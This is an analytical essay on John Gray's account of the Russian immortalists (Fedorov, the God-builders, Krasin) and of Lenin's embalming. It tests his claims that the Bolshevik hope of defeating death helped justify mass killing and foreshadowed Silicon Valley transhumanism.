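# John Gray on the Soviet God-builders, Lenin's embalming and the Bolshevik hope of defeating death

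## The God-builders and other Russian plans to abolish death

Between the 1870s and the 1920s, a number of Russian philosophers, engineers and revolutionaries argued that human beings could and should abolish death by their own means, a belief called immortalism. Some were Orthodox Christians. Others belonged to the Bolsheviks, the revolutionary Marxists whom Vladimir Lenin led to power in 1917, or moved in circles close to them. Their ideas may have shaped what the Soviet state did with Lenin's body. Lenin died on 21 January 1924, Soviet leaders decided in March to preserve the body for the long term, and the mausoleum on Moscow's Red Square opened to visitors on 1 August. Visitors saw an embalmed corpse, in which chemicals had stopped decay and preserved Lenin's appearance.

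The British philosopher John Gray, an emeritus professor of European thought at the London School of Economics, connects the belief with Lenin's body in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). The title is Gray's translation of the name given in 1924 to the Soviet commission on Lenin's funeral; other translators call it the Commission for Perpetuating the Memory of Lenin. The magazine New Humanist lists the book's three parts as "Cross-Correspondences", "God-building" and "Sweet Mortality". The first is about British psychical researchers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who hoped to show scientifically that the mind outlives the body and who collected texts that mediums had supposedly taken down from the dead. The second is about Russia. The religion think tank Theos describes the brief third part as in effect a postscript, with a few contemporary examples of people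 who expect science to let them escape death. Gray traces the Russian story back to Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox librarian, as does *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, Tenner's review of the book.

### Fedorov and the debt to the dead

Fedorov (1829–1903) was the illegitimate son of a prince and worked for twenty-five years at the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, now the Russian State Library. Young (2013) recounts in *Russian Thought Lecture 9* that he lived on tea and hard rolls and had almost no furniture. Fedorov published nothing while alive. After his death, two followers compiled his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which came out in 1906 and 1913. The publisher gave it away free.

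Fedorov's common task was to use science to physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He meant this literally. Dostoevsky heard of the idea from one of Fedorov's followers and wrote back in 1878 to ask whether Fedorov really meant that the dead would return "in fact, in person, actually, in bodies".

Fedorov thought death was disintegration, caused by a blind natural force that keeps killing people because they remain passive before it. He believed that God had made human beings in his own image, and therefore as makers, so passivity was a failure of duty. Christ had shown them what to do but had left open how to do it. Fedorov also thought it would be dangerous to wait for a miracle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he believed that God would raise the dead even if humanity did nothing, but that this resurrection would save only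 the elect and leave the rest to eternal punishment. He therefore saw human science as the way to save everybody.

The task had to include the dead as well as the living, partly because of how Fedorov understood kinship. He held that someone else can take the place of a citizen or a comrade but not of a father, and that the memory of a father is not the same as the father himself. Love for one's parents therefore requires bringing them back. In *The Collective Body*, a review of Anya Bernstein's book on this tradition, *The Future of Immortality*, Pinkham describes a "resurrectory debt", in which the duty usually owed to future generations is owed to past ones.

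Fedorov's case for resurrection was also an attack on progress. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, show how much of his thought grew out of the famines of the late nineteenth century and anger at a civilisation that treated its dead as a necessary sacrifice for its improvement. Fedorov called this "generational egoism", and wrote that "progress is true hell". Immortality for the last generation alone would make that egoism permanent. He therefore wrote, in a translation excerpted in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, that "for the living immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead". The impossibility is moral, because Fedorov thought that no person could become complete except as part of a complete humanity.

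Fedorov's plan to resurrect the dead required space travel for two reasons. He supposed that some particles from dead bodies had scattered beyond the Earth, so research teams would have to collect them from the Moon, the planets and further out. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live, and he proposed to settle them on other worlds, perhaps in synthesised bodies that could stand the conditions there. Both reflected a more general ambition to "assume control over everything that nature now controls", from the weather to the courses of the planets.

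Fedorov did not explain how anyone was to rebuild a person from dust. The historian Andrzej Walicki, whom Young quotes, saw in this an almost magical faith in human mastery over nature. Young answers that Fedorov at least had a theory of why the knowledge was missing. He thought the learned had never worked on the one problem that mattered. That theory gives a reason to start looking for the knowledge, but no reason to expect to find it.

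Chepurin and Dubilet note that Fedorov counted socialists among the enemies of the common task. He complained that they asked about wealth and poverty when the deeper inequality was between the living and the dead. A Bolshevik who wanted to take over the plan would have had to drop God, the veneration of ancestors and the suspicion of progress, which were most of Fedorov's reasons for it.

### What the God-builders wanted to worship

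God-building grew out of a different worry, that the revolution of 1905 had failed and that during it an Orthodox priest, Father Gapon, had moved the workers of St Petersburg more effectively than any Marxist agitator. In the spring of 1908 two Bolshevik intellectuals, Anatoly Lunacharsky and the physician and philosopher Alexander Bogdanov, joined the novelist Maxim Gorky at his house on Capri. Williams (1981) writes in *Myth and Authority in Early Soviet Culture* that they shared an interest in using religion to keep Bolshevism alive. Gorky was famous, and the party depended on his money. Lunacharsky, a critic who loved the theatre, later became the first Soviet commissar of enlightenment, in effect the minister of education.

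Lunacharsky set out the doctrine in *Religion and Socialism*, published in two volumes between 1908 and 1911. He thought traditional religion was false and that the powerful used it to exploit the poor. But it also encouraged moral feeling and gave people a sense of belonging and purpose, and he doubted that plain atheism or a mechanical version of Marxism could do as much. He therefore proposed that people worship humanity, writing that "God is humanity in its highest potential." Because that humanity did not yet exist, believers were to love what people might become. Their love would help bring it about, and in that sense they would be building a god. They were not to worship individuals, however great.

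Lunacharsky imagined rituals for the new religion, with temples, symbolic plays, and prayers to progress, humanity and human genius. Praying together was meant to bind people emotionally into one body and prepare them for common action. According to Williams, it would teach the masses to give up the "I" for the "we".

Gorky wrote in the same spirit. In a 1905 letter quoted in *The Other Bolsheviks*, a history of Lenin's rivals within the faction, he told Gapon that socialism "must become the religion of the working man". His short novel *The Confession* (1908) ends with its hero, Matvey, praying to god-building and feeling joined for ever to the people. *Millenarian atheism* quotes him calling the people "the master and miracle-worker of the world". By 1913 Gorky had defined God as the set of ideas that "awaken and organise social feelings" and so tie the individual to society.

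None of this implies that anyone's body will survive. Lunacharsky said so explicitly in 1918: "Man as collectivist is immortal. Only the individual is mortal." Fedorov wanted each dead person back because no one else could take that person's place, but for Lunacharsky the person dies while the collective and its memory last. Williams connects this idea with the physicist Ernst Mach and the self-taught socialist philosopher Joseph Dietzgen, for whom the separate self was something of a fiction, which would leave nothing for personal immortality to preserve.

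Gray defines the God-builders differently in *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, as a section of the Bolshevik intelligentsia that believed science would give humans "god-like powers, including immortality". In *Science and It's obsession with Death*, an essay that summarises the book, Gray (2011) names Gorky, Lunacharsky and the engineer Leonid Krasin among them, and says they thought science might defeat death "someday, perhaps quite soon". The reference to god-like powers is fair, given Matvey's miracle-working people, but the claim about immortality is a problem, because Gray means that people will stop dying or will come back, and Lunacharsky meant something close to the opposite.

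Williams gives Gray some support. He credits the God-builders as a group with a religious vision of the conquest of death, and he says that Bogdanov, like Fedorov, looked forward to physical resurrection. So the circle on Capri probably included people of both views. Being a God-builder therefore doesn't show what a man expected to happen to a corpse. That has to be established person by person, and Lunacharsky's published words count against Gray.

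### Lenin's objection

Lenin had attacked the Capri group in print in 1909, in *Materialism and Empiriocriticism*, but he was ruder in private. In the autumn of 1913 Gorky published an article telling Russians to put aside "god-seeking", a fashion among intellectuals for new paths to God, "for the time being". He added that people create gods. Lenin replied furiously in a letter, *To Maxim Gorky*, written on 13 or 14 November. He wrote that god-seeking differs from god-building "no more than a yellow devil differs from a blue devil", and that "all worship of a divinity is necrophily". A day later he enclosed the letter with a calmer one, in which he asked Gorky not to be angry and wondered whether the remark about god-building had been a joke.

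Beneath the abuse, Lenin makes a political argument: a priest "without his robes", who preaches a clean and democratic god, does more harm than a crude priest because he is a thousand times harder to expose and expel. Gorky defended himself, and Lenin's second letter *To Maxim Gorky*, from later that month, attacked his definition of God. Lenin argued that an idea's effect depends on the relations between classes, whatever its author intends, and that in Russia the idea of God helped the tsar and the clergy to keep people down. Gorky had put a "sugary coating" on that idea. Lenin also thought Gorky was wrong about the history, because primitive communities had curbed selfishness by living together, and belief in God had only taught the oppressed to trust the god of their oppressors.

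Gray calls the remark about necrophilia shrewd, and given Lenin's later embalming it is hard to disagree. But Lenin was attacking worship of every kind. Neither letter mentions a plan to abolish death, though the second survives without its opening. This is modest evidence that those who argued over God-building in 1913 did not take it to include such a plan, since a promise to raise the dead would have given a materialist in that mood an easy target. Gray argues that Lenin was closer to the God-builders than he liked to think, because he too wanted science to bring about a paradise on earth. Gray may be right, but sharing that hope is a much looser connection than sharing a belief in resurrection. *Pravda* first printed the November letter on 2 March 1924, less than six weeks after Lenin's death.

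### Krasin, and the people who did mean the body

Gray's account of Lenin's body depends most on Krasin, an engineer and practical organiser. In 1905, while Lenin was abroad, Krasin and Bogdanov ran the Bolsheviks' finances inside Russia, and *The Other Bolsheviks* describes Krasin as the person through whom Gorky's contributions passed. He later became Soviet trade minister and a leading member of the funeral commission. Gray counts him as a God-builder and a disciple of Fedorov, based on a 1921 speech about resurrecting great men and Krasin's plan to freeze Lenin. If that reading is right, Krasin belongs less with Lunacharsky than with a scattered set of Russians who wanted to free actual people from death.

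The best known of these was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who in 1903 worked out the basic mathematics of space travel. Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, quotes his programme as "the perfection of man and the liquidation of all imperfect forms of life". Tsiolkovsky expected that people who left the Earth would in time become bodiless and undying. Fedorov, by contrast, wanted to bring back every human being, including the imperfect ones. Writers now group the two men under Russian cosmism, a later label for thinkers who tied the conquest of death to the settlement of space, and many describe Tsiolkovsky as Fedorov's pupil. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, says only that the two "might have met" when Tsiolkovsky was a teenager.

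Siddiqi, a historian of Soviet rocketry, also doubts Gray's broader claim, which others have made too, that cosmism became part of the Soviet space programme. Tsiolkovsky was a mystic, and Siddiqi does not think his mysticism can be separated from his mathematics. But enthusiasm for space in the 1920s also came from popular science, Jules Verne and H. G. Wells, the Bolshevik cult of technology, and exhibitions such as those in Kiev in 1925 and Moscow in 1927.

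Gray reports that the slogan "Dead of the world, unite!" comes from a manifesto published in Petrograd in 1920, but he does not say who wrote it. The Biocosmists, an anarchist group that Alexander Svyatogor and the poet Alexander Yaroslavsky founded in December 1920, also combined revolution with resurrection. A biographical note to Svyatogor's *The Doctrine of the Fathers and Anarchism Biocosmism* gives their slogan as "Immortalism and Interplanetarism" and dates both their break with the other anarchists and their own manifesto to December 1921. A 1922 manifesto, quoted in ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018), declared two basic human rights: to exist, which covered "immortality, resurrection, rejuvenation", and to move freely in cosmic space.

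The Biocosmists' text *Biocosmic poetics* demands "the realisation of personal immortality", with no collectivist qualification. The group started a club in Moscow, the Creatorium, and published a fourteen-page poem described in Atlas Obscura as a work about cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. Svyatogor wrote for the Bolshevik press and had a job in a Soviet ministry, so the authorities knew such people. But the group was a fringe of poets and anarchists, and none of them had been put in charge of Lenin's body.

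Bogdanov came closest to an experiment. Williams finds in his writings the hope that scientific medicine would one day conquer death. The method he settled on was blood exchange, in which two people each received some of the other's blood. Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment* says that he promoted transfusions from the young as a source of eternal youth. The procedure fit his view that the boundary between one self and another was not very firm. It was much less ambitious than Fedorov's task, because even if it had worked perfectly, it would have kept the living young without bringing back the dead. In 1926 Bogdanov became head of a new state institute for blood transfusion in Moscow. Two years later he died from exchanging blood with a sick student.

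## Gray's case that the Bolshevik hope foreshadowed transhumanism

Gray regards Krasin and the other Russian immortalists as forerunners of today's transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. He thinks the two groups are attempting much the same thing, though transhumanists have better technology. He begins his argument in Victorian London.

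### Darwin and the missing afterlife

Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) opens on 16 January 1874, when Charles Darwin went to a séance at his brother's house, found it "hot and tiring" and left before anything happened. The novelist George Eliot and Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton were there too, and all three worried that spiritualism would hold back science. Gray thinks Darwin had created much of the demand for spiritualism, because if humans had evolved like other animals, there was no obvious reason why they should survive death when other animals did not.

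Gray's main example is the Cambridge moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick could find no argument that gave a selfish person a reason to behave well, so he thought morality made sense only if God had arranged for duty and self-interest to agree in the end, perhaps in another life. But he had lost his Christian faith and wanted proof of an afterlife. He became the first president of the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated mediums and exposed many frauds. Gray says Sidgwick "looked to science for salvation from science", and spends much of the book showing other people doing the same.

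Most physicists in Darwin's time expected the sun to cool until nothing could live on Earth, and Darwin wrote that it was "an intolerable thought" that humans should improve for so long and then be annihilated. Gray takes such remarks as a sign that Darwin never fully accepted his own theory, in which evolution has no goal. Many people preferred the theory of the French naturalist Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Gray says the God-builders did too. Lamarck's theory would have appealed to them because it implied that people could improve the species by deliberately changing themselves.

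Gray calls this use of science "a channel for magic". *Our obsession with immortality* (Sheather, 2011) quotes his definition of magic as the belief that "for the human will, empowered by knowledge, nothing is impossible". That belief fits Fedorov, who wanted to steer the planets, but it fits poorly with thinking that ageing is a medical problem that may have a solution, because someone who thinks so can accept that many other things are impossible.

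Gray also claims that Darwinism "cannot be reconciled with any idea of a post-mortem world". Because species shade into one another, he asks how only one of them could have an afterlife. Theos' *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray* (2011) replies that this question is awkward for believers but that science cannot settle it. The philosopher Clancy Martin makes a similar point in his New York Times review of the book, arguing that very little follows from the fact that humans are animals. Both objections seem right, but they barely weaken Gray's history, which requires only that educated people felt Darwin had ruled out an afterlife, as Sidgwick plainly did.

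Darwinism explains the Cambridge half of Gray's book much better than the Russian half. *Dreams of Heaven*, an otherwise hostile review in First Things, accepts Gray's view that both groups were reacting to Darwin, but this is less clear for the Russians. Fedorov started from famine and the debt to dead parents, and Lunacharsky and Gorky took up religion after the failed revolution of 1905. Fedorov did object to the blindness of nature, and Tenner reports Gray's view that the Bolsheviks refused to think of themselves as "the spawn of chance", but almost any revolutionary might have felt that way with or without Darwin.

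### A new kind of human being

Sidgwick's circle hoped to discover that people survive death, whereas the Russians in Gray's account meant to abolish death. Gray attributes this difference to the collapse of belief in gradual progress in Russia. People there who still hoped for a better world, he argues, came to expect it through catastrophe. They would destroy human nature as it was and make a new one.

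According to The Irish Times' *Looking for the great hereafter*, Gray disagrees with most Western critics, who see the Soviet Union as the product of excessive economic rationalism or a cold murderous logic. He thinks it was Gnostic. The Gnostics were early Christian heretics who believed that knowledge could free people from a badly made world, and Gray thinks the Bolsheviks wanted to free people from nature in a similar way.

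Lenin is the difficult case for Gray's argument because he held power and despised God-building. Gray answers that Lenin objected to the religion but shared the aim of creating a new kind of human being. The Russian part of Gray's book begins with Lenin's remark about a future ape puzzling over a human skull, which Linster (2011) quotes in *The Quest for Immortality*. The remark implies that Lenin did not think of the human species as permanent.

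There is better evidence for this step than Gray uses. In *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray*, a review for Philosophy Now, White wonders why Gray says so little about Trotsky's idea of raising average intelligence to the level of Aristotle, or about the experiments in crossing humans with apes that White says Stalin authorised. Gray does discuss Trofim Lysenko, who dominated Soviet biology under Stalin and held, like Lamarck, that organisms inherit acquired traits. This evidence all supports Gray's claim that leading Bolsheviks wanted a new kind of human being, but it isn't about living for ever.

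Gray uses H. G. Wells as an example from outside Russia. Years before he visited Russia in September 1920, Wells had proposed that "an intelligent few", in Gray's summary "scientists, engineers, aviators, commissars", should seize control of evolution, after which humans would eventually become like gods. He made the trip at Gorky's suggestion, carrying a letter from Lenin. His meeting with Lenin was not a great success. Wells called Lenin an "amazing little man", but by Trotsky's account Lenin said "Ugh! What a philistine!" about Wells.

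Wells is useful to Gray because he reached a similar conclusion without being a Bolshevik or a God-builder. If evolution has no direction, an ambitious person may conclude that somebody ought to give it one, and a clever reader can easily imagine being one of the few who would. Wells eventually lost this faith. The Washington Examiner's *Live and Let Live* retells Gray's explanation that Wells discovered his lover Moura Zakrevskaya, who had also been Gorky's lover, was spying on him for the Soviet secret police, and that after being so wrong about his own life he had little reason to think he could manage evolution.

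Moura changed her identity to suit her circumstances, and Gray uses lives like hers to argue that a person is only a loose bundle of experiences, as the philosopher David Hume thought. The self that people want to save from death would then hardly exist. First Things objects that people who had to deceive the secret police to survive are a poor sample for drawing conclusions about everyone. That seems right, although there are better arguments for Hume's view than Moura's story.

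### Did the hope of abolishing death help to justify killing?

Gray's most serious charge is that the Bolshevik hope of defeating death led to mass killing. In his account, the human animal had to change before death could end, and he calls this "a task that required killing tens of millions of people". Linster quotes another sentence, in which Gray writes that countless humans had to die "so that a new humanity could be free of death".

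Readers disagree about how strong Gray's claim is. Tenner takes him to mean that the idea of overcoming death by remaking humanity inspired experiments on people and then mass murder. The blurb for the Penguin paperback, *The Immortalization Commission* (2012), also lists the killings of the Stalinist terror among the effects of such ideas. But the journalist Jones, who interviewed Gray and liked the book, writes in *Human Quest For Immortality* (2011) that the quest "did not lead directly to the mass deaths". Jones makes the more cautious claim that the willingness to treat people as fodder for a future superman "went hand in hand with the terrors".

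Several reviewers thought Gray had described the terror without connecting it to the hope of immortality. White could not see how Gray's list of Soviet crimes related to hopes of surviving death. The Irish Times's mostly admiring review complained that the Russian chapters begin "merely rehearsing some awful facts". Publishers Weekly's review of *The Immortalization Commission* was harsher and said that Gray had linked the longing for immortality to the atrocities by free association.

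Gray could answer that his argument doesn't require any executioner to have read Fedorov. An ideology can make killing easier by teaching officials to see living people as raw material. The end of death is about the largest benefit anyone could offer in return, and a large enough benefit makes almost any sacrifice look acceptable. Fedorov had pointed to this danger in his attack on progress. He called it hell to sacrifice the living for a future they would never share, and a Bolshevik who hoped for a deathless future but gave up on resurrecting all the dead would have been left with that bargain.

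This answer shows how immortalism could have contributed, but not that it did. Showing that would require at least one Soviet official who defended shootings or famine on the ground that death itself would one day end, and none of the reviewers mentions one. The jobs the known God-builders held also weaken the case. Lunacharsky ran education and Krasin ran trade, while Lenin and Stalin, as Jones notes, scoffed at the group's aims.

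Gray's wider theory also makes the claim less necessary. The Humanist's review of his 2018 book *Seven Types of Atheism* explains that he traces political ideologies since the French Revolution to Gnosticism and to millenarianism, the belief that Christ's return will begin a thousand-year kingdom. In secular form, millenarianism becomes the belief that one great upheaval will end human conflict for good. That belief could explain much revolutionary violence in places where nobody was planning to abolish death. Gray has a reasonable case that the wish to remake human nature helped to excuse Soviet killing, but the more specific claim about immortality remains a conjecture.

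### The comparison with Silicon Valley

The last part of the book turns to the present, and mainly to the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a Singularity, an explosive growth of knowledge and machine intelligence that will transform human life. He believes one result will be mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Gray calls philosophies of progress "secular religions of salvation in time" and counts the Singularity among them. He compares it to process theology, whose mostly American adherents thought God was emerging within the human world, much as the God-builders had imagined a deified humanity. BMJ's *Book Review* (2011) said there might be something in this but called it "woefully underargued".

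Gray made this case at more length in 2014, in his article about Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. The two men and the Russian venture capitalist Yuri Milner were setting up a foundation to award prizes for research on extending life, and Google had recently hired Kurzweil. Gray admits that nothing suggests the two events were linked. He finds three similarities between these efforts and the earlier Russian ones.

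Gray starts with the religious ideas behind both movements. Fedorov said openly that he was carrying out a Christian promise. Gray thinks American transhumanists also draw on Christianity, though they seem less aware of it. He calls the Singularity a "recycled version" of the apocalypse that some American Christians expect, and uploading a "high-tech Rapture", after the belief that the faithful will rise bodily to heaven. The parallels are real, but they don't show that transhumanist ideas came from Christian ones, and Gray offers little else in support.

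Fedorov wanted to raise everybody, but Gray says his disciples were mainly interested in exceptional people such as Lenin. He argues that life extension would also be selective, because it is expensive and the rich would get most of it, and that a society in which the richest lived several times as long as everyone else would be ugly and probably unstable. This worry is sensible, but the two kinds of selection are quite different. Choosing a great man to revive means judging his worth, whereas high prices are a problem with many new medical treatments, and subsidies or falling costs might reduce it. Moreover, the Biocosmists claimed immortality as a right for everyone.

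Third, Gray argues that people who dream of technological immortality forget how fragile societies are. They write as if today's institutions "are themselves immortal", though the last century had a great depression, two world wars and totalitarian states. This may be a fair criticism of Silicon Valley, but it is an odd parallel with the Bolsheviks, who had just overthrown a state and fought a civil war and were unlikely to forget that institutions can collapse. Gray does note that Lenin's body outlasted the state he founded, which illustrates how states perish but also means that people kept looking after the body when the state was gone.

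Gray concedes several differences. Knowledge and technology have advanced greatly since the 1920s. Interest has shifted from cryonics to freeing the mind from the body altogether, while genetic engineering and nanotechnology have raised hopes of halting ageing. The Russians expected a planned communist economy to bring about the future, whereas the Americans are enthusiastic capitalists. Gray even thinks major advances in life extension are likely fairly soon. So he objects to the hope of escaping death altogether but not to the research itself.

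### From American Christianity to Plato

By 2017 Gray had changed his account of where the idea came from. That year he reviewed *To Be a Machine*, the journalist Mark O'Connell's book about transhumanists, which describes a small demonstration outside Google's headquarters in February 2014, where placards read "Immortality now!" and "Google, please, solve death". "History continues by being forgotten," Gray wrote, complaining that O'Connell said little about the movement's forerunners, among whom Gray counted the cosmists.

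In this essay Gray traces transhumanism to Platonism and Gnosticism. Transhumanists, he says, think of people as sparks of consciousness that live in bodies but could leave them. He considers this a mystical idea that conflicts with the materialism they profess. He thinks they ultimately want to escape contingency, meaning exposure to accident and events. Ancient mystics wanted that too, but they understood that it meant giving up their individuality, and they tried to erase their own desires. Transhumanists, by contrast, expect to become immortal "on terms of their own choosing".

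This criticism is sharper than the one about the Rapture, but it makes Fedorov a worse forerunner of transhumanism. He wanted to restore dead bodies from their scattered particles, which a Platonist would have had no reason to do. Among the Russians, Tsiolkovsky and Gorky are closer matches. Tsiolkovsky expected humans to become bodiless, and Gorky imagined science dissolving matter and replacing embodied humans with beings of pure thought, a vision the Washington Examiner describes as "a kind of cyberdream". Among the examples in Gray's book, Gorky's vision is a closer precursor to mind uploading than Lenin's embalming.

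In *Seven Types of Atheism* (2018), Gray again traced transhumanism to a different source. The contents page lists "Transhumanism as techno-monotheism" under the chapter "A Strange Faith in Science". Gray argues that several kinds of atheism keep the shape of the religion they reject, and The Humanist reports that he considers transhumanism the most radical case of science turned into religion. He places Wells's ruling scientific elite under the same type of atheism, but Marx's revolution under another, modern political religion. By 2018, then, he was putting Kurzweil and the communists in separate categories, though he still thought both had inherited their hopes from Christianity.

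### Resemblance, influence and a lasting need

The claim that the Russians foreshadowed transhumanism may mean only that the two movements are alike, but it may also mean that the Russians influenced the Americans or that both express a need human beings have always had. Gray clearly asserts the likeness, and in some cases he is right. Gorky's beings of pure thought resemble uploaded minds, and Krasin would resemble a cryonicist if he really froze Lenin to revive him. The comparison fits badly for Lunacharsky, who expected individuals to die, and for Fedorov, whose duty to his ancestors has no counterpart in the transhumanism Gray describes.

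Gray claims influence within Russia, from Fedorov to the God-builders and from cosmism to the Soviet space programme. He does not claim that these ideas influenced Californian transhumanism, though some of his readers suppose he does. He calls the Russian ideas "antecedents" and told Jones that Kurzweil's are "a resurfacing of this dream". When he names a source for American beliefs, it is Christianity, Plato or the Gnostics. He does not comment even on Milner, a Russian who funds longevity research.

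This matters because Tenner thinks the book tries to discredit modern immortalism through its "tainted lineage", and a lineage exists only if the later ideas descend from the earlier ones. A commenter under Linster's review asked whether the book traced such a descent. If it didn't, he said, the argument was only that some unpleasant people once wanted immortality, so wanting it must be unpleasant. That is unfair to Gray's other arguments, but without evidence of influence, the Soviet killings are at most a warning by analogy.

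Gray's main claim is that the hope of defeating death comes from a human need. He writes that the hopes behind Lenin's mausoleum "have not been surrendered in the slightest", and he takes the wish to live for ever as a sign that human beings are still "the death-defined animal". Yet his own book contains evidence that this wish is not universal. He notes that Hindus and Buddhists have traditionally seen endless continuation as something to escape, and that people who find life senseless may want to die for good.

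The later idea of techno-monotheism also suggests a different explanation. Gray calls monotheism "a local cult", and Genealogies of Modernity's *The Monotheism of John Gray* (2019) reads him as saying that the West cannot escape its Christian origin. If so, transhumanists inherited their hope from a particular religion, and it is weaker evidence about human beings in general. Perhaps both explanations are partly right, and nearly everyone fears death, but the hope of continuing for ever as the same person comes from Christianity. That would fit Fedorov and Kurzweil equally well. It would also imply that the hope should be weaker where monotheism never took hold, but Gray cannot test this with examples from Britain, Russia and the United States.

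## Was Lenin's body preserved in the hope of reviving him?

Krasin may well have hoped to revive Lenin, but the commission in charge of the body almost certainly did not, and it came close to burying him. Gray's comparison between the Bolsheviks and today's cryonicists depends on what happened in the winter of 1924. In his article about Brin and Zuckerberg, Gray writes that before Lenin was embalmed "the possibility of reanimating his body was actively considered", and that Krasin tried to freeze Lenin in the hope of returning him to life. A review of Gray's book in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) goes further and describes the tomb as a laboratory for the eventual resurrection of Lenin's body and mind.

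### From the autopsy to the mausoleum

Lenin died on 21 January at Gorki, an estate outside Moscow. The pathologist Alexei Abrikosov carried out an ordinary autopsy, removing the brain and internal organs and cutting the main arteries, through which embalmers could have pumped their chemicals. He then temporarily embalmed the body to last until the funeral on 27 January. *In the Flesh* (Litvinova, 2016) reports that Abrikosov later said he would not have cut the arteries if he had known about the later embalming.

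On 22 January the Soviet Central Executive Committee set up a funeral commission under Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police. The body went on display in Moscow's House of Unions, where it was minus 7 degrees indoors. The historian Konstantin Tarasov says that about a million people came in three days. He writes in *Why Isn't Lenin Buried?* that the commission now thought of keeping the body for at least a month. On 26 January the commission announced that the coffin would stay in a crypt open to the public, because many delegations could not reach Moscow in time for the funeral. Builders had already put up a temporary wooden mausoleum on Red Square. On 30 January Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, asked readers of *Pravda* not to let their sorrow turn into worship.

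Commission members began to talk of keeping the body for a "possibly long time", but they had no way to do it. Frost held off decay until late February. Then dark spots spread over the skin and the eye sockets lost their shape. The architect Alexander Pasternak, brother of the poet Boris, painted a watercolour of the corpse in nine tones of decomposing flesh. Some of the methods experts suggested would not have preserved the body for long. The commission rejected another, the kind of fluid anatomists use to keep specimens in jars, because of how the body would look. Tarasov says the members were by this point leaning towards burial.

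Vladimir Vorobyov, a professor of anatomy in Kharkiv, had already embalmed several bodies successfully. He and the biochemist Boris Zbarsky proposed another option, a chemical mixture that would stop the corpse from rotting, drying out or changing colour. Vorobyov was reluctant to take the job because he was out of favour with the government and afraid of what would happen if he failed. On 25 March the party announced that it would try to preserve the body for the long term, and Vorobyov started work the next day.

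The London Review of Books describes the procedure in its review of a memoir by Zbarsky's son Ilya, who also worked on the body. The embalmers slit the skin and muscles so that fluid could get in, then soaked the corpse for about three months in glycerine, potassium acetate and water. They needed a rubber bath for this, so Dzerzhinsky called in a factory's workers on their day off to make one. The embalmers also put in false eyeballs and sewed the lips and eyelids shut. The mausoleum opened to visitors on 1 August.

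### The German refrigerator

Gray has given two different accounts of Krasin's attempt to freeze the body. In 2014 he wrote that Krasin used a refrigerator imported from Germany and that condensation made the decay worse. According to his 2011 newspaper article, Krasin built a cooling system towards the end of January. When it failed, by this account, Krasin insisted that freezing could still work with double glazing and a better refrigerator, which he wanted to get from Germany.

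Other accounts fit the earlier version better. Litvinova says that the government gave Krasin permission to acquire freezing equipment in Germany, and that preparations were still under way in early March when Vorobyov and Zbarsky made their proposal. Zbarsky argued that the body would keep decomposing even at low temperatures. The London Review of Books reports that the leadership ordered refrigeration equipment from abroad and that the party's Central Committee voted for freezing in March. Neither account says the equipment arrived. But The Stalin Era's *necro leninism*, an essay based largely on the work of the historian Nina Tumarkin and the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, mentions a working cooling system with a backup unit.

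Most probably, Krasin cooled the wooden mausoleum with equipment he already had, and the government ordered German freezing equipment but never used it. That weakens Gray's description of the mummy as the relic of "a failed experiment in cryonic resurrection", because anyone who wanted to show a corpse to the public for several weeks would have tried to keep it cool. Deep freezing would have been closer to cryonics, but it seems never to have begun.

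### What Krasin believed

The best evidence for Krasin's hope is a speech he gave in January 1921 at the funeral of Lev Karpov, a Bolshevik chemist who had helped to organise the Soviet chemical industry. As Gray quotes him, Krasin was certain that science would become all-powerful, that it would be possible "to recreate a diseased organism and resurrect great historical figures", and that Karpov would be among them. "Diseased" is probably a mistake for "deceased", which appears in another English version and makes more sense, because a sick organism needs to be cured rather than recreated. The passage that The Stalin Era quotes from Tumarkin also mentions resurrecting great historical figures, so Krasin's main point does not depend on the doubtful word.

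It's reasonable to think that Krasin meant this promise, because it is so strange and specific, although people say hopeful things at funerals and calling Karpov a great historical figure was generous. But the promise doesn't explain why he wanted to freeze Lenin, since Karpov has an ordinary grave by the Kremlin wall. If Krasin expected science to revive a man whose body nobody was preserving, he presumably thought, like Fedorov, that it could do so from whatever remained. He might still have believed that a frozen body would make the work easier, but he didn't say so in the speech.

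Gray also cites an article that Krasin published soon after Lenin's funeral, "The Architectural Immortalisation of Lenin", which Gray says appeared in *Izvestia*. A French translation of what seems to be the same article, *À propos du mausolée et des monuments à Lénine* (1924), gives the source as *Pravda* of 7 February. In the translation, Krasin writes that the site of the tomb will matter more to humanity than Mecca or Jerusalem, and that the building should last for centuries or even for ever.

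The rest of the article is about architecture. Krasin doubts that marble could survive the Moscow climate and suggests granite or Siberian jade. To avoid spoiling Red Square, he would put at least three quarters of the tomb's height underground, with a platform for speeches on top. He also imagines a long Lenin Avenue leading to a hilltop palace with a museum, a library and a swimming school. He never suggests that Lenin might come back. He calls the failure to persuade Lenin to sit for a few good portraits "irreparable", which is weak evidence that he didn't expect to see him again. As a minister, he might have kept any hope of reviving the dead out of the newspapers, but he had spoken openly of such a hope at Karpov's funeral.

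Konstantin Melnikov, the architect who designed the first sarcophagus, credited Krasin with the idea of permanently preserving and displaying the body, according to Tumarkin. Melnikov wrote in a 1965 memoir that his glass design suggested "the fairy tale of the sleeping princess". Jonathan Platt, whose essay is introduced in Representations' *Lenin's Bodies & Buildings*, connects this with a poem by Pushkin in which the princess rises from her crystal coffin, and takes it as a hint that Lenin might be resurrected. So the idea of Lenin waking up had occurred to Melnikov by 1965, and perhaps when he designed the sarcophagus. But he was describing a design, and wanting to display the body isn't evidence of a plan to revive it.

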